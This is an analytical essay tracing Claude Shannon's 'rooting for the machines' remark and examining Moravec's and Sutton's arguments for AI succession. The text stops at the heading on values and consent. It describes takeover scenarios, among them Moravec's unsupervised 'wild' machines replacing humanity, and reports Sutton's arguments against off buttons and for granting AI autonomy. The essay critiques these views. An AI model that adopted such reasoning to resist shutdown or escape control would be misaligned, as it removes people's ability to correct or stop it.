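# Claude Shannon's remark "I am rooting for the machines" and the debate over AI succession

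## What Shannon said in 1987 and how it has been quoted since

Claude Shannon (1916–2001) was an American mathematician and electrical engineer who founded information theory, the mathematical study of how to measure information and send it reliably over a noisy channel. He was also among the first to work on artificial intelligence. In 1950 he published a paper on programming a computer to play chess, and in 1955 he, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester signed the proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College from which the field took its name. In August 1987 *Omni*, an American magazine of science reporting and science fiction, printed an interview in which Shannon said that he was rooting for the machines. A few answers later he said he could picture humans one day being to robots as dogs are to humans.

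People who quote these two answers usually run them together, which makes them sound like a position in the debate over AI succession. AI succession means that AI systems replace humans in the leading role on Earth, whether or not humans survive. Successionism is the view that this change would be good, or at least that nobody should resist it. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Richard Sutton have both argued at length for views of this kind. Moravec regarded intelligent machines as humanity's children, and Sutton holds that succession is inevitable and that people should welcome it. Shannon left only a few spoken answers and some scattered lines on the subject.

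It helps to distinguish three outcomes when reading those answers. Surpassing means that machines do things better than humans do, subordination means that humans live on under machines, and replacement means that humans cease to exist and machines remain. A chess computer that beats every grandmaster has surpassed humans at chess without subordinating anyone, and a person can cheer for it without wishing for subordination or replacement.

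### The interview

The journalist Anthony Liversidge interviewed Shannon at his house a few miles from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The interview probably took place in 1986, the year before it appeared in *Omni*, because Shannon mentions a conference in Brighton "last year" that was held in 1985. A longer version, *Profile of Claude Shannon*, opens the volume of Shannon's collected papers. According to a note there, the article had appeared "in a slightly different form" in *Omni*.

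Much of the conversation is about toys. Shannon, then about seventy, showed his visitor juggling machines and unicycles. He read out the annual growth rates of his shares and laughed at them, and explained how he had once tried to beat roulette with a small computer. Intelligent machines came up by way of chess. Shannon owned a roomful of chess computers; he had found a shop in Los Angeles that sold many kinds and bought one of each. He no longer played, but his wife Betty, also a mathematician, recalled a game in Moscow in which he had briefly worried the Soviet champion Mikhail Botvinnik.

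Liversidge then asked whether Shannon found it depressing that chess computers were getting so strong. "I am rooting for machines," Shannon said. "I have always been on the machines' side." Betty Shannon added that some people got very angry when he said that. Her comment means he had said it before, often enough for her to know how people took it.

Shannon immediately went on to a subject that Liversidge had not raised. "Whether people are going to be replaced by machines, I don't know," he said, and called it a hard question. He thought machines might be able to do almost everything better than people within a century or so. They already did a lot of things better, he said. A car goes faster than any runner, and machines do all kinds of factory work. "The highly intellectual stuff," he said, would come later.

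By "replaced," Shannon may have meant machines taking over tasks, as cars and factories did, rather than human extinction. A listener in the 1980s would most naturally have thought of people losing their jobs. Whichever he meant, he said he did not know.

The interviewer next asked about Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who had reportedly denied any basic distinction between man and machine. Shannon answered yes and no. He was an atheist who believed in evolution and thought people were basically machines, though far more complex than any that people had yet built. For someone who holds this view, rooting for the machines is less hostile than it sounds, although Shannon did not connect the two answers.

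The conversation turned to robots only after this. Liversidge asked whether they would be complex enough to be friends of people, and Shannon thought so, but not soon. He said he could very easily imagine being friends with one himself. He saw no limit to the capability of machines. Microchips were getting smaller and faster, and he could see them getting better than people. He could visualize a future in which "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". Liversidge then asked about a robot President of the United States. Shannon replied, "Could be!", but said that by then nobody would speak of the United States any more, because it would be "a totally different organization".

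Shannon made the comparison with dogs at the end of an answer about friendship, and the reason he gave was a difference in ability. The remark is therefore mainly about machines surpassing humans. But a dog also has an owner, and Shannon could imagine a robot president after the end of the United States, so he had human subordination at least partly in mind. He said he was rooting for the machines when the subject was chess computers getting stronger. He said he had "always" been on their side, which is broader than chess, but he expressed no preference in his later answers, including the one about dogs.

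### The magazine's version and the longer one

Wikiquote's *Claude Elwood Shannon* has a volunteer transcription of the *Omni* wording. This transcription differs from the text in the collected papers on several of the points that readers of the remark disagree about.

| Passage | Liversidge, collected papers | *Omni*, as transcribed on Wikiquote |
|---|---|---|
| Chess computers | "I am rooting for machines", with no laugh | "I am rooting for the machines!", with "Ha-ha!" at the end of the answer |
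| Betty Shannon on other people's reaction | They get "very angry" | They get "livid" |
| Whether machines will replace people | "I don't know"; "a hard question" | "I can't say", of machines "that have gotten smarter in all things" |
| Machines better at almost everything | "It may be possible within a century or so" | "Within a century or so, machines will be doing almost everything better" |
| Friendship with robots | Two questions; "quite a way away" | One question; no remark about the time it will take |
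| The comparison with dogs | "sometime in the future" | "a time in the future" |

The laugh printed with the remark in *Omni* is weaker evidence that Shannon was joking than it seems. The longer text in the collected papers marks no laughter at the answer on chess, though it does elsewhere, for example when Shannon reads out his shares and when he says his master's thesis was the start of a great career. *Omni* also has another laugh that the longer text lacks, a "Ha-ha-ha!" after Shannon admits to a file of unfinished papers. Either the magazine's editors added laughs to enliven the interview or someone removed them from the longer text, and without the tape nobody can tell which. Liversidge's introduction describes Shannon's gruff laugh and the "constant merriment" of the household, so a laugh at the chess answer would have been in character. It would not show that he was joking, since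 he also laughed about shares he really owned.

More importantly, Shannon predicts in *Omni* what he only says may be possible in the longer, collected version. The collected version's rambling sentences look closer to speech, and its hedge fits how he discussed the same question in 1989, when he called it "plausible" that machines would be beyond humans in a few decades. Still, both versions were edited, and the collected one is not a full transcript, since it omits a question about mathematics that appears in *Omni*. The points that matter most for the quotation's later history are the same in both: Shannon was asked about chess first, then declined to say whether machines would replace people, and later gave the answer about dogs to a different question.

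### The joined quotation

In the popular version, Shannon visualizes "a time when we will be to robots what dogs are to humans" and then says he is rooting for the machines. This version reverses the order of his two answers and omits the questions and everything said between the answers. It also tidies the grammar slightly, changing "can visualize" to "visualize" and "as dogs are" to "what dogs are".

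Reversing the order of the two remarks accounts for most of the change in meaning. In the interview, "the machines" are primarily chess computers that people fear will beat them. In the joined quotation, they are the robots of the previous clause, which are to humans as owners are to dogs. Shannon's stated preference about machines surpassing people thus becomes a preference for people being subordinate to machines, and the quotation omits his "I don't know" about replacement. Each half of the quotation is close to something he said, but neither printed text of the interview contains the wish that the halves express together.

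The joined quotation was circulating within days of Shannon's death on 24 February 2001. On 1 March, Fehlinger (2001), in *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine*, passed it on to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would carry humans beyond their biological limits. He got it from a friend, who got it from the Usenet group alt.obituaries, where it followed a death notice and was credited to *Omni*, 1987. It was still two sentences then, with a full stop after the comparison to dogs. The same message gives Shannon's formula for channel capacity as C = B log₂(S/N), omitting the "1 +" that belongs inside the logarithm, so whoever wrote it may have been working from memory.

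The joined version may have come from someone quoting from memory, or from the magazine itself. Magazines often print a striking line in large type beside an interview or under a photograph, and an editor could have combined the two answers to make one. That would explain why the wording is so stable from 2001 onward and why the earliest known use credits *Omni*. It is not known whether the August 1987 issue contains such a caption or pull quote, but checking the printed pages would settle it.

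Fehlinger added no comment beyond the subject line, which calls the words a "sentiment". Many readers of that list would already have agreed with it. An undated episode of a daily podcast from the technology site Gigaom uses the quotation to ask listeners whether they are rooting for the machines too, and whether they would like a benevolent robotic overlord who kept them safe and supplied or prefer the present, more troubled society. In this use, the joined quotation is plainly about subordination, and Shannon is presented as someone who has already chosen. (Roughly) Daily's blog post *I visualize a time when we will be to robots what dogs* puts the line at the head of a tribute to Shannon's early work on machine learning. A note adds that he "may or may not have been kidding", which is as much as a reader can know from the quotation alone.

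The most elaborate and least reliable treatment of the remark is TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon*, of 29 August 2026. Its headline presents the words as "a warning about superintelligent AI", but the article describes the comparison with dogs as far from a doomsday scenario. It finds in the comparison "companionship, mutual love and respect" and a loyalty that would secure humanity's place in a world under machine intelligence. It also places the remark in a conversation about artificial neural networks and the limits of digital computers.

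None of this fits the interview well. Shannon's remark is unlikely to have been a warning, since he was rooting for the machines and had just said that he was not depressed by their getting better. The mention of neural networks is a mistake, perhaps a garbled memory of some later questions about how the human brain copes with unreliable neurons. The companionable reading is closer to the interview than the headline is, because Liversidge had asked about friendship. But TechRadar does not mention that question, and the article added the love and loyalty itself, whereas the reason Shannon gave was faster microchips.

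Writers on AI risk and on succession seem to have made little use of the remark. It is quoted mainly on its own, in obituaries, on podcasts and in quote-of-the-day columns, and there is no sign that it shaped anyone's argument for or against machine successors.

### Shannon's other remarks about machines

Shannon talked about the future of machines on several occasions besides the interview, and his tone varied. Soni and Goodman (2017) collect several of these statements in *The Man-Machines*, a chapter of their biography *A Mind at Play*. In a 1963 profile for *Vogue*, he said that machines would in the long run be "a boon to humanity", and that the point was to make them so as rapidly as possible.

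Shannon went much further in a later interview that the biographers quote. He expected invention to replace biological evolution, with people building machines "smarter than we are and so we're no longer useful". The machines would also last longer and have replaceable parts, whereas a surgeon can do little for a human body except cut something out of it. Soni and Goodman present Shannon as being in an optimistic mood here. Of his more serious-sounding statements, this one comes closest to describing succession, because humans lose their function to something better made. He did not say that he wanted this to happen, or what would become of people who were no longer useful.

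Shannon's harshest line accompanies four goals he set for artificial intelligence in 1984, to be reached by 2001. He wanted a chess program that was world champion, a poetry program with a piece accepted by the *New Yorker*, a program that proved the Riemann hypothesis (an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers) and, "most important", a stock-picking program that beat the prime rate by 50 percent. Reaching these goals, he wrote, might start a "phase-out" of humanity, which he called "stupid, entropy-increasing, and militant", and replace it with the computer, a friendlier and more logical species. Futility Closet's *Things to Come* reprints the goals and this sentence from a photo caption in the biography. It also dates them to 1984 but does not identify where Shannon first wrote them.

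Phasing out the human race in favor of another species means replacing it, and nothing in the *Omni* interview is as blunt. Soni and Goodman call the line half-joking, and a sentence or two earlier they speak of a cheerfulness that had curdled into misanthropy. Shannon, a keen investor, was clearly joking when he ranked a stock-picking program above a proof of the most famous conjecture in mathematics. "Entropy-increasing" is a pun from the man who had made entropy a measure of information, and it is an absurd complaint against humans because computers increase entropy too. Shannon knew this: he explained to Liversidge that creating order in one place always increases disorder overall. "Militant" involves no such pun and may be the serious part.

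IBM's Deep Blue met the chess goal four years early when it defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The goal in mathematics matches what Shannon told Liversidge. In the *Omni* text on Wikiquote, he expects computers to prove theorems "that have been sitting around that nobody's proved", but thinks they will take much longer to create whole new branches of mathematics. In 2017, Soni and Goodman gave him partial credit for the stock-picker because computers by then carried out most share trading, though executing trades is much easier than beating the prime rate by half.

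On 2 November 1989, two years after the *Omni* interview appeared, John Horgan asked Shannon whether he worried that machines would take over some human functions. Horgan's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory* reproduces parts of the conversation. Shannon replied that machines might solve problems people had long wondered about and reduce menial labor. He was not really worried about machines taking over altogether: "I think so long as we build them, they won't take over."

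Shannon's reassurance to Horgan is hard to reconcile with his remark that humans would be to robots as dogs are to humans, since dogs live under human control. He may have changed his mind in the three years or so between the two conversations, or the comparison may have been about intelligence rather than who gives the orders. The second explanation is simpler, since he also told Horgan that machines might be beyond humans within a few decades, and evidently saw no conflict between that and his lack of worry. On this reading, he expected machines to surpass humans but doubted that humans would be subordinate to them. But his reassurance depends on people continuing to build the machines, and Horgan's published excerpts do not include what Shannon expected once machines could build each other.

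## Hans Moravec's case for machines as humanity's children

Hans Moravec thought that once machines could build each other, they would carry on human culture without humans, and that humans should be glad of it. Born in 1948, he spent most of the 1970s at Stanford trying to get a robot to cross a room. By 1979 it succeeded three times out of four, taking five hours to cover 90 feet. He then moved to Carnegie Mellon University, where he ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory and set out his case in detail in two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999).

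### Descent by culture

Moravec's argument starts from what one generation passes on to the next, which for most of the history of life was almost entirely genes. In *After Life* (1989), an article he adapted from *Mind Children*, he calls learning a faster kind of evolution, because an animal can try something new without growing a new body for each experiment. Animals that could teach by example, and later people with language, passed on what they had learned. Writing, printing and computers then let people store knowledge outside their heads. A modern engineer has much the same genes as a Stone Age hunter, so nearly everything that separates the two comes from knowledge that earlier generations passed on.

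Culture still depends on living people, but Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines will sooner or later know enough to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Then "our DNA will find itself out of a job", he wrote, as culture passes from one generation of machines to the next.

From this forecast, Moravec argues that the machines would be humanity's children. If people care more about passing on their knowledge and projects than their genes, whoever inherits the knowledge and projects is their descendant in the sense that matters. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, he calls the machines "ourselves in more potent form". They might even be closer heirs than biological children, because a machine could inherit everything its parents knew, while children must learn everything afresh and lose most of their parents' knowledge when the parents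 die.

Moravec argues that good parents want their children to outdo them, so people should give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He also had a practical reason. He told Charles Platt, for the 1995 *Wired* profile *Superhumanism*, that humans in their present form will eventually face something they cannot survive, such as a comet, an incurable disease or a change in the sun, but that their machine descendants might survive it.

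A reader can accept Moravec's history and even his forecast without accepting that machines would be humanity's children, because that depends on what people value in their children. Moravec argues convincingly that shared genes are not essential. Adoptive parents love their children, and he himself had two stepchildren. He is less convincing when he relies on inevitability. At a panel discussion, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, he put the possibility of stopping such technologies at "essentially zero", because they need no special materials and every small improvement helps one company grow at another's expense. But death has always been inevitable, and Moravec still thought a good deal about how to avoid it. Similarly, the inevitability of machine successors may be a reason to prepare for them, but it is no reason to welcome them.

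### The retina and the timetable

Moravec based his dates on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its function is unusually well understood and computer vision programs do something similar. About a million nerve fibers leave the retina, and each reports roughly ten times a second on whether there is an edge, a spot or a movement in its patch of the image. A program needs at least 100 instructions to work out one such result. Matching the retina therefore takes

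1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and takes up 100,000 times the volume. In *Mind Children*, Moravec chose 10,000 as a compromise between the two ratios, which gave an estimate of 10 trillion instructions per second for the brain. That was about a million times the power of a late-1980s desktop computer. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so a millionfold improvement would take forty years, until about 2028.

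For *Robot*, Moravec scaled by volume alone, so the chapter preview, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives a figure of 100 trillion instructions per second. Computing costs had meanwhile begun to fall faster, and in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) he recalled that the new calculation put this much power in a $1,000 machine by about 2030.

Nobody knew whether the rest of the brain works as the retina does. The mathematician Roger Penrose, reviewing *Mind Children* in *The New York Review of Books* (1990), thought too little was known for such extrapolations to carry much weight. But at the rate of improvement Moravec used in 1988, a tenfold error in the totals moves the date by less than seven years. Whether enough computing power would produce a mind at all is more uncertain, since someone still has to find the right programs.

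In 2026 the hardware forecast looks good. A gaming graphics card that went on sale in 2025 for about $2,000 can do roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, although these are more specialized than the instructions Moravec was counting. His forecast of how intelligence would arrive looks less accurate. He expected robotics to make the fastest progress on the hardest problems, with machines advancing from a lizard's spatial sense to a mouse's adaptability, a monkey's imagination and finally human reasoning, each stage taking about a decade. The first of these "universal robots", due around 2010, would clean bathrooms and repair cars. Such a robot is still not an ordinary household product, while AI systems that learned mostly from text and code outdo most people at mathematics and programming.

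In the preface to *Robot* (1998), Moravec wrote that his schedule was probably "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run". He told Platt that by around 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots. It is too early to judge that prediction, but it looks less bold now than it did in 1995.

### Retirement and what follows it

Moravec expected living humans to lose their jobs first and to be comfortable without them. "We will retire the entire human race," he told the artist and writer Dike Blair in the early 1990s, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*. Under his plan, governments would tax companies run by robots and use the money for pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth.

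Humans would still be in charge at this stage, because they would have programmed the robot companies to obey the law and pay their taxes. Platt suggested that the companies would look for loopholes and that the arrangement seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec replied, and he called the design of the machines and of the laws that control them "the most important thing humanity ever does".

In his scenario, people lose control of machines in space when a company with a robot research station among the asteroids goes out of business and its machines carry on unsupervised. They compete, redesign themselves and turn the matter around them into better brains, until they want the Earth's matter as well. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," Moravec said, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". His synopsis of *Robot* distinguishes "tame" machines,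 which people could induce to look after them for a while, from "wild" ones beyond human constraints, and he thinks the future belongs to the wild ones.

Moravec therefore predicts that machines will surpass humans and later replace them. He says little about machines subordinating humans, since in his account humans remain the masters until shortly before they are replaced. He fully endorses machines surpassing humans, and he accepts the replacement because he does not regard it as a loss. When Platt spoke of the machines bringing about "our demise", Moravec replied, "But I don't consider it a demise." He said the robots would be a continuation of humanity, and would no more mean its extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents.

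That comparison omits that when a generation of adults dies, other human beings remain, and the dead were not usually killed by their children. Moravec does predict extinction in the ordinary sense of the word, and *Mind Children* describes a world in which "the human race has been swept away". Yet Kirkus Reviews (1988) said of the same book that "the robots won't take over" and that Moravec had opted for symbiosis. The reviewer was probably thinking of the book's other prospect for living humans, which was to become machines themselves.

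### Uploading

Uploading means copying or moving a human mind into a computer. Moravec had the idea in high school. He asked a fellow student to suppose that someone replaced a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, and asked at what point the person would stop being human. His essay *Dualism Through Reductionism* gives a fuller version, in which a robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient and examines a clump of about 100 neurons. The surgeon writes a program that imitates the clump, gives it the same inputs and checks that its outputs match. Relays then let the patient switch between the neurons and the program by pressing a button. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the neurons and goes on to the next clump, until the whole brain has become software. In *Mind Children*, the surgeon works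 through the brain layer by layer, and the patient wakes in a new body.

The procedure is gradual because, if losing one clump does not kill the patient, it is hard to say which later loss would. Moravec concludes that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, whatever material supports it. He calls this view "pattern identity" and contrasts it with "body identity", according to which the finished copy is an impostor and the patient is dead.

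Penrose found the operation horrific and doubted that the button would prove anything. He argued that patients might not notice losing a small part of the brain, and that as they lost more, less of them would be left to notice, until their awareness was gone. This is a good objection to the test, because an accurate simulation would make the patient report that nothing had changed whether or not anyone was still having experiences. But the objection does not prove that awareness would fade, and Moravec could answer that people also have only behavior by which to judge whether others are aware.

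Even a successful upload would not preserve a recognizable human being for long. In *After Life*, the uploaded person runs a thousand times faster, alters their capacity for boredom and exchanges memories with others, until most of what they remember happened to somebody else. In *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989), a review of *Mind Children* for *The New Yorker*, the novelist and poet Brad Leithauser suggested that man may make himself extinct on the day he becomes immortal. Uploading would let some people join their successors, but the human species would still disappear.

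Uploading also fits awkwardly with the image of the contented parent, since parents who were glad to be outgrown would have no need to become one of the children. Moravec describes uploading as his solution to "the annoying certainty that we will be overtaken", and in *After Life* he calls the thought of being upstaged by artificial progeny disappointing.

### The religious reading

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has argued that these hopes are structured like Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, such as the Book of Revelation. Geraci and Robinson (2019) summarize the parallels in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*. Moravec divides the world into mind and body, and feels alienated because bodies learn slowly and die. He looks forward to a glorious new world of computation, whose inhabitants have left their bodies behind. He also expects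 a period of comfort on Earth before biological life ends, much as Christ reigns for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem.

The match is close, and Moravec partly accepted it. He had been raised Catholic and rebelled as a teenager, but he told Platt that his ideas about resurrection were in some ways "not so different from those of early theologians". He thought future machines might reconstruct the dead by calculating the past in complete detail. Penrose dismissed this as "a total misconception", because nobody could ever know the physical state of the world accurately enough.

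Syed Mustafa Ali, writing in the same symposium, criticized Geraci for overlooking the history and politics of race and colonialism, but this does not support Moravec's case. A defender could reply that a forecast may resemble scripture and still be true. That seems right about the computing estimate, whose accuracy depends on its own figures. The resemblance is a bigger problem for Moravec's optimism. In Revelation, God guarantees that the new world will be good. Moravec has no such guarantee, so his optimism depends on the machines really being like children.

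### What children share with their parents

Human children resemble their parents in important ways without anyone having to arrange it. They have the same kind of body and the same basic needs, and they are born ready to form attachments and learn from the people around them. Parents influence their children's values but do not have to design a capacity for affection first.

In *Robot* (1999), Moravec says that intelligent machines will "share our goals and values" because they will grow from humans and learn human skills. Today's language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, fit this picture of cultural inheritance better than anything that existed when he wrote. But a machine can learn what people value without sharing those values, and developers give these models a lot of further training to make them behave as people want.

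Moravec's own account implies that the likeness would take work. He told Platt that a household robot would have its owner's interests at heart "because that's how it's programmed", and he wrote in his synopsis that keeping tame machines protective of humans requires "advance planning and diligent maintenance". The wild machines would get no such maintenance and would evolve by competition, which would preserve a human value only if it helped them compete. It is hard to see how kindness toward humans would help once humans had nothing to offer. The analogy is therefore weakest for the machines he expects to inherit the future.

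Moravec could reply that human descendants drift too. A Stone Age parent would find much of modern life incomprehensible or shocking, and few people think this wronged those ancestors. But people today still feel pain, love their children and enjoy company, and nothing in Moravec's competition ensures that machines would do anything comparable. Penrose pointed out that if the philosopher John Searle is right that computation alone does not produce consciousness, machines could outperform humans and leave the planet to "insentient robots". Moravec told Blair that a robot with models of itself and of others would have something very close to human consciousness. If he is wrong, humans would be giving way to machines that experience nothing, unlike parents giving way to their children.

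### Moravec and Shannon

*Mind Children* came out in October 1988, fourteen months after *Omni* printed Shannon's interview. Moravec and Shannon both thought that humans were a kind of machine, and both had worked with John McCarthy, who signed the Dartmouth proposal with Shannon and was later Moravec's adviser at Stanford. There is no evidence that either cited the other. Moravec's 2004 history of his own predictions discusses McCarthy's views but does not mention Shannon.

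Shannon came closest to Moravec in the later interview that his biographers quote, where he expected invention to take over from biological evolution. But unlike Moravec, he gave no reasons for rooting for the machines and described no line of descent connecting them to humanity. His comparison with dogs doesn't imply one, because dogs are people's companions, not their ancestors. It also assumes that humans will still be around to keep the robots company, whereas Moravec expects them to survive only as uploads, simulations or memories.

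## Richard Sutton's case that succession is inevitable and should be welcomed

Richard Sutton shares much of Moravec's conclusion but argues for it mainly by claiming that nobody is in a position to stop the process. He gives no date, whereas Moravec calculated when computers would be powerful enough to match a brain. Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it rewards. In March 2025 he and Andrew Barto won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science.

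Sutton presented his view in *AI succession*, a talk at a 2023 conference in Shanghai. Park and Tegmark (2023) attack the talk in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*. In the passages they quote, Sutton calls succession inevitable, says that people should not fear or resist it, and asks why anyone would want more intelligent beings "kept subservient to us". They also attribute to him the statement that people should "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Moravec had used those words about 25 years earlier, so Sutton was probably quoting him, and Park and Tegmark probably left out the attribution.

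### The four premises

Sutton laid out his reasoning step by step in September 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He gave four premises:

1. No government or organization controls the world, and people do not agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
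4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. Patel accepted all four premises and the conclusion.

The words "or augmented humans" make the conclusion easier to defend but also weaker. If people with mechanically improved minds took the leading role, humans of a kind would still be in charge. The four premises could therefore all be true without AI systems taking over from humans.

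The premise about understanding intelligence is doubtful, but the argument does not depend on it. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind*. According to *迎接被深度“去权”的未来* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, he wrote that AI is grown more than designed and that the results of large-scale training surprise even its creators. If developers can build superintelligence without understanding it, succession could come anyway, and perhaps sooner.

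The claim that people will go beyond human-level intelligence is the safest of the four. The human level is not a natural stopping point for a machine. Patel mentioned AlphaGo, the program that could beat any human Go player, and its successor AlphaZero, which could beat AlphaGo every time. A company that had built a machine as capable as its best engineers would have a strong commercial reason to build a better one.

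The link between intelligence and power is looser than Sutton suggests. Humans dominate chimpanzees largely because they are more intelligent, but the most intelligent humans do not run the world. Power also depends on property, weapons and the loyalty of other people, none of which a chess program gains by beating every grandmaster. AI systems could still gain power if people kept handing decisions to them, because a company or an army that relied on them would defeat rivals that did not. But that would require that nobody could restrain the competition, so much of the argument depends on Sutton's premise that nobody controls the world.

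### Whether people could prevent it

Governments have sometimes agreed to give up a technology even though nobody controls the world. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, every country eventually committed to phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. That was an easier case than AI, because manufacturers had substitutes to sell and no government expected a military advantage from refrigerants.

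*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty and describes developers who race while fearing catastrophe as "stuck in a collective action problem". Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but a developer who slows down alone falls behind. This makes a race likely but not inevitable, because an agreement that each side could check would change what it was rational for the others to do. Sutton's premises therefore support the conclusion that succession is likely unless people coordinate, but to call it inevitable, he also needs to show that they never will.

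Events in 2026 make that harder to assume. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding responsibly at full speed for long.

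These calls are evidence that many of the people leading AI development would like a way to slow it, but not that anyone can. Amodei opposes a general pause, and pacing development would only delay the same outcome. The calls are evidence against the idea that AI must advance as fast as possible whatever anyone wants, but they do little to show that people could prevent succession for good.

Sutton would probably be suspicious of them. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports a speech in which he said that certain organizations and people stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it. Laboratories could gain from rules that kept out smaller rivals. That would be a reason to examine the laboratories' proposals, but it has no bearing on whether coordination is possible.

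Sutton could reply that he is only claiming succession will come eventually. A ban has to hold every year, whereas someone has to build superintelligence only once. If a ban had a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting five centuries. This is a serious point, although it assumes enforcement never improves. But a delay of a century or more would give people time to learn to build machines that treated them well. By the same arithmetic, nuclear war would be inevitable, and governments still have good reason to delay it.

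Sutton also opposes the kind of control that might prevent succession. In the abstract of his February talk in Los Angeles, *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), he warns against "centralized control based on fear/safety" and recommends decentralized cooperation. He thus treats the lack of central control both as a reason succession is inevitable and as something worth preserving. These positions are consistent, since a failed attempt at control could still do harm. But if influential people follow his advice, their doing so will make succession more likely.

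Believing that succession is inevitable can have the same effect. Park and Tegmark's paper includes a mathematical model of a movement against the replacement of humans by AI. Each member decides whether to pay a cost, c, to help unite the movement. If victory is worth B to a member, and unity would raise the chance of victory from q₀ to q₁, then paying is worthwhile when

(q₁ − q₀) × B > c.

Suppose victory is worth ten times the cost and unity would raise the chance of victory from 10 to 40 percent. The expected gain from uniting is then three times the cost, so members should unite. But members who think defeat is certain will put both chances at zero, see no gain and not unite, which makes defeat more likely. The model cannot predict who would win a real dispute over AI, but this point does not depend on its details.

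David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, also worries about humans becoming obsolete but draws a different lesson. *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, an article from the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute, lists four steps he recommends: tracking AI's influence, overseeing and regulating it, making it easier for people to organize, and learning how to steer civilization. Nobody knows whether these steps would be enough, but Sutton's premises do not rule out that they would be.

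### Reasons to welcome succession

Sutton gives several reasons for welcoming succession, separate from his argument that it is inevitable. He needs them because someone can believe succession is inevitable and still dread it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a man at a large AI laboratory who expected a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. He thought it was too late to stop this, but said it was "not my preferred outcome".

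Sutton starts with science, telling Patel that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds and that building intelligent machines would be a great success in that effort. This is a good reason to be proud of the discovery, but it does not follow that people should put the machines in charge, just as a biologist can be proud of understanding a virus without releasing it.

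He then asks people to take the viewpoint of the universe rather than that of humans. In his history, dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things are "replicators", which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. People can have children, for example, without knowing how a child's intelligence works. Now humans are bringing about an age of design, in which intelligent beings understand how they work and can therefore change themselves deliberately. Sutton calls this one of the four great stages of the universe and thinks humans should be proud of starting it.

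Pachocki's description of AI as grown more than designed is a much bigger problem here than for the argument about inevitability. If developers don't understand the minds they produce, those minds do not yet belong to an age of design in Sutton's sense. Sutton's own research may not change this. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that he has founded a company, Oak Lab, to build AI that learns continually on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. In Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview about the company, Sutton says that such a system must work out its own concepts from experience, because "no one can say what the right abstractions are" in advance. Its designers would understand how it learns, but they might not understand the mind that results.

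Even if the history is right, a later stage of the universe is not necessarily a better one. The universe has no preferences, so taking its point of view cannot settle what people should want. Sutton seems partly aware of this, since he told Patel that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring and celebrate them, or as something alien and be horrified. Moravec had argued that machines would in fact be humanity's children because they would inherit its culture. Sutton's version is harder to refute, but it gives a horrified person less reason to change their mind.

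The comparison with children also underlies Sutton's doubts about control. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton argued in 2023 that it may be desirable and even necessary to grant advanced AI systems autonomy one day. Later, in an interview for an essay that *The Wall Street Journal* published in October 2025, Sutton asked the writer David A. Price whether a parent would want a button for turning off a child who did the wrong thing. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reprints the exchange.

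No decent parent would want an off button for a child, because pressing it would kill the child. Turning off an AI system is a comparable wrong only if the system has interests of its own, and even then its owner might be able to restart it unharmed. Parents do restrain small children, and allow them more freedom after seeing how they turn out. The comparison gives people a reason to treat AI systems decently if those systems turn out to have experiences, but it doesn't show that people should give up the means of stopping a system before they know what it will do.

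Sutton's last reason is that the present is not so good that it must be preserved. He told Patel that the current situation was "pretty bad" and that humanity's record was far from perfect, so he was open to change. Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that he would want to know which kind this one would be. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but he warned them against feeling entitled to it because they were here first. He thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future develop as one wants.

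This modesty is attractive, but it applies at least as much to the people building the machines. A laboratory that creates a successor to humanity imposes its choice on everyone else, including people who would have refused.

### Values and consent

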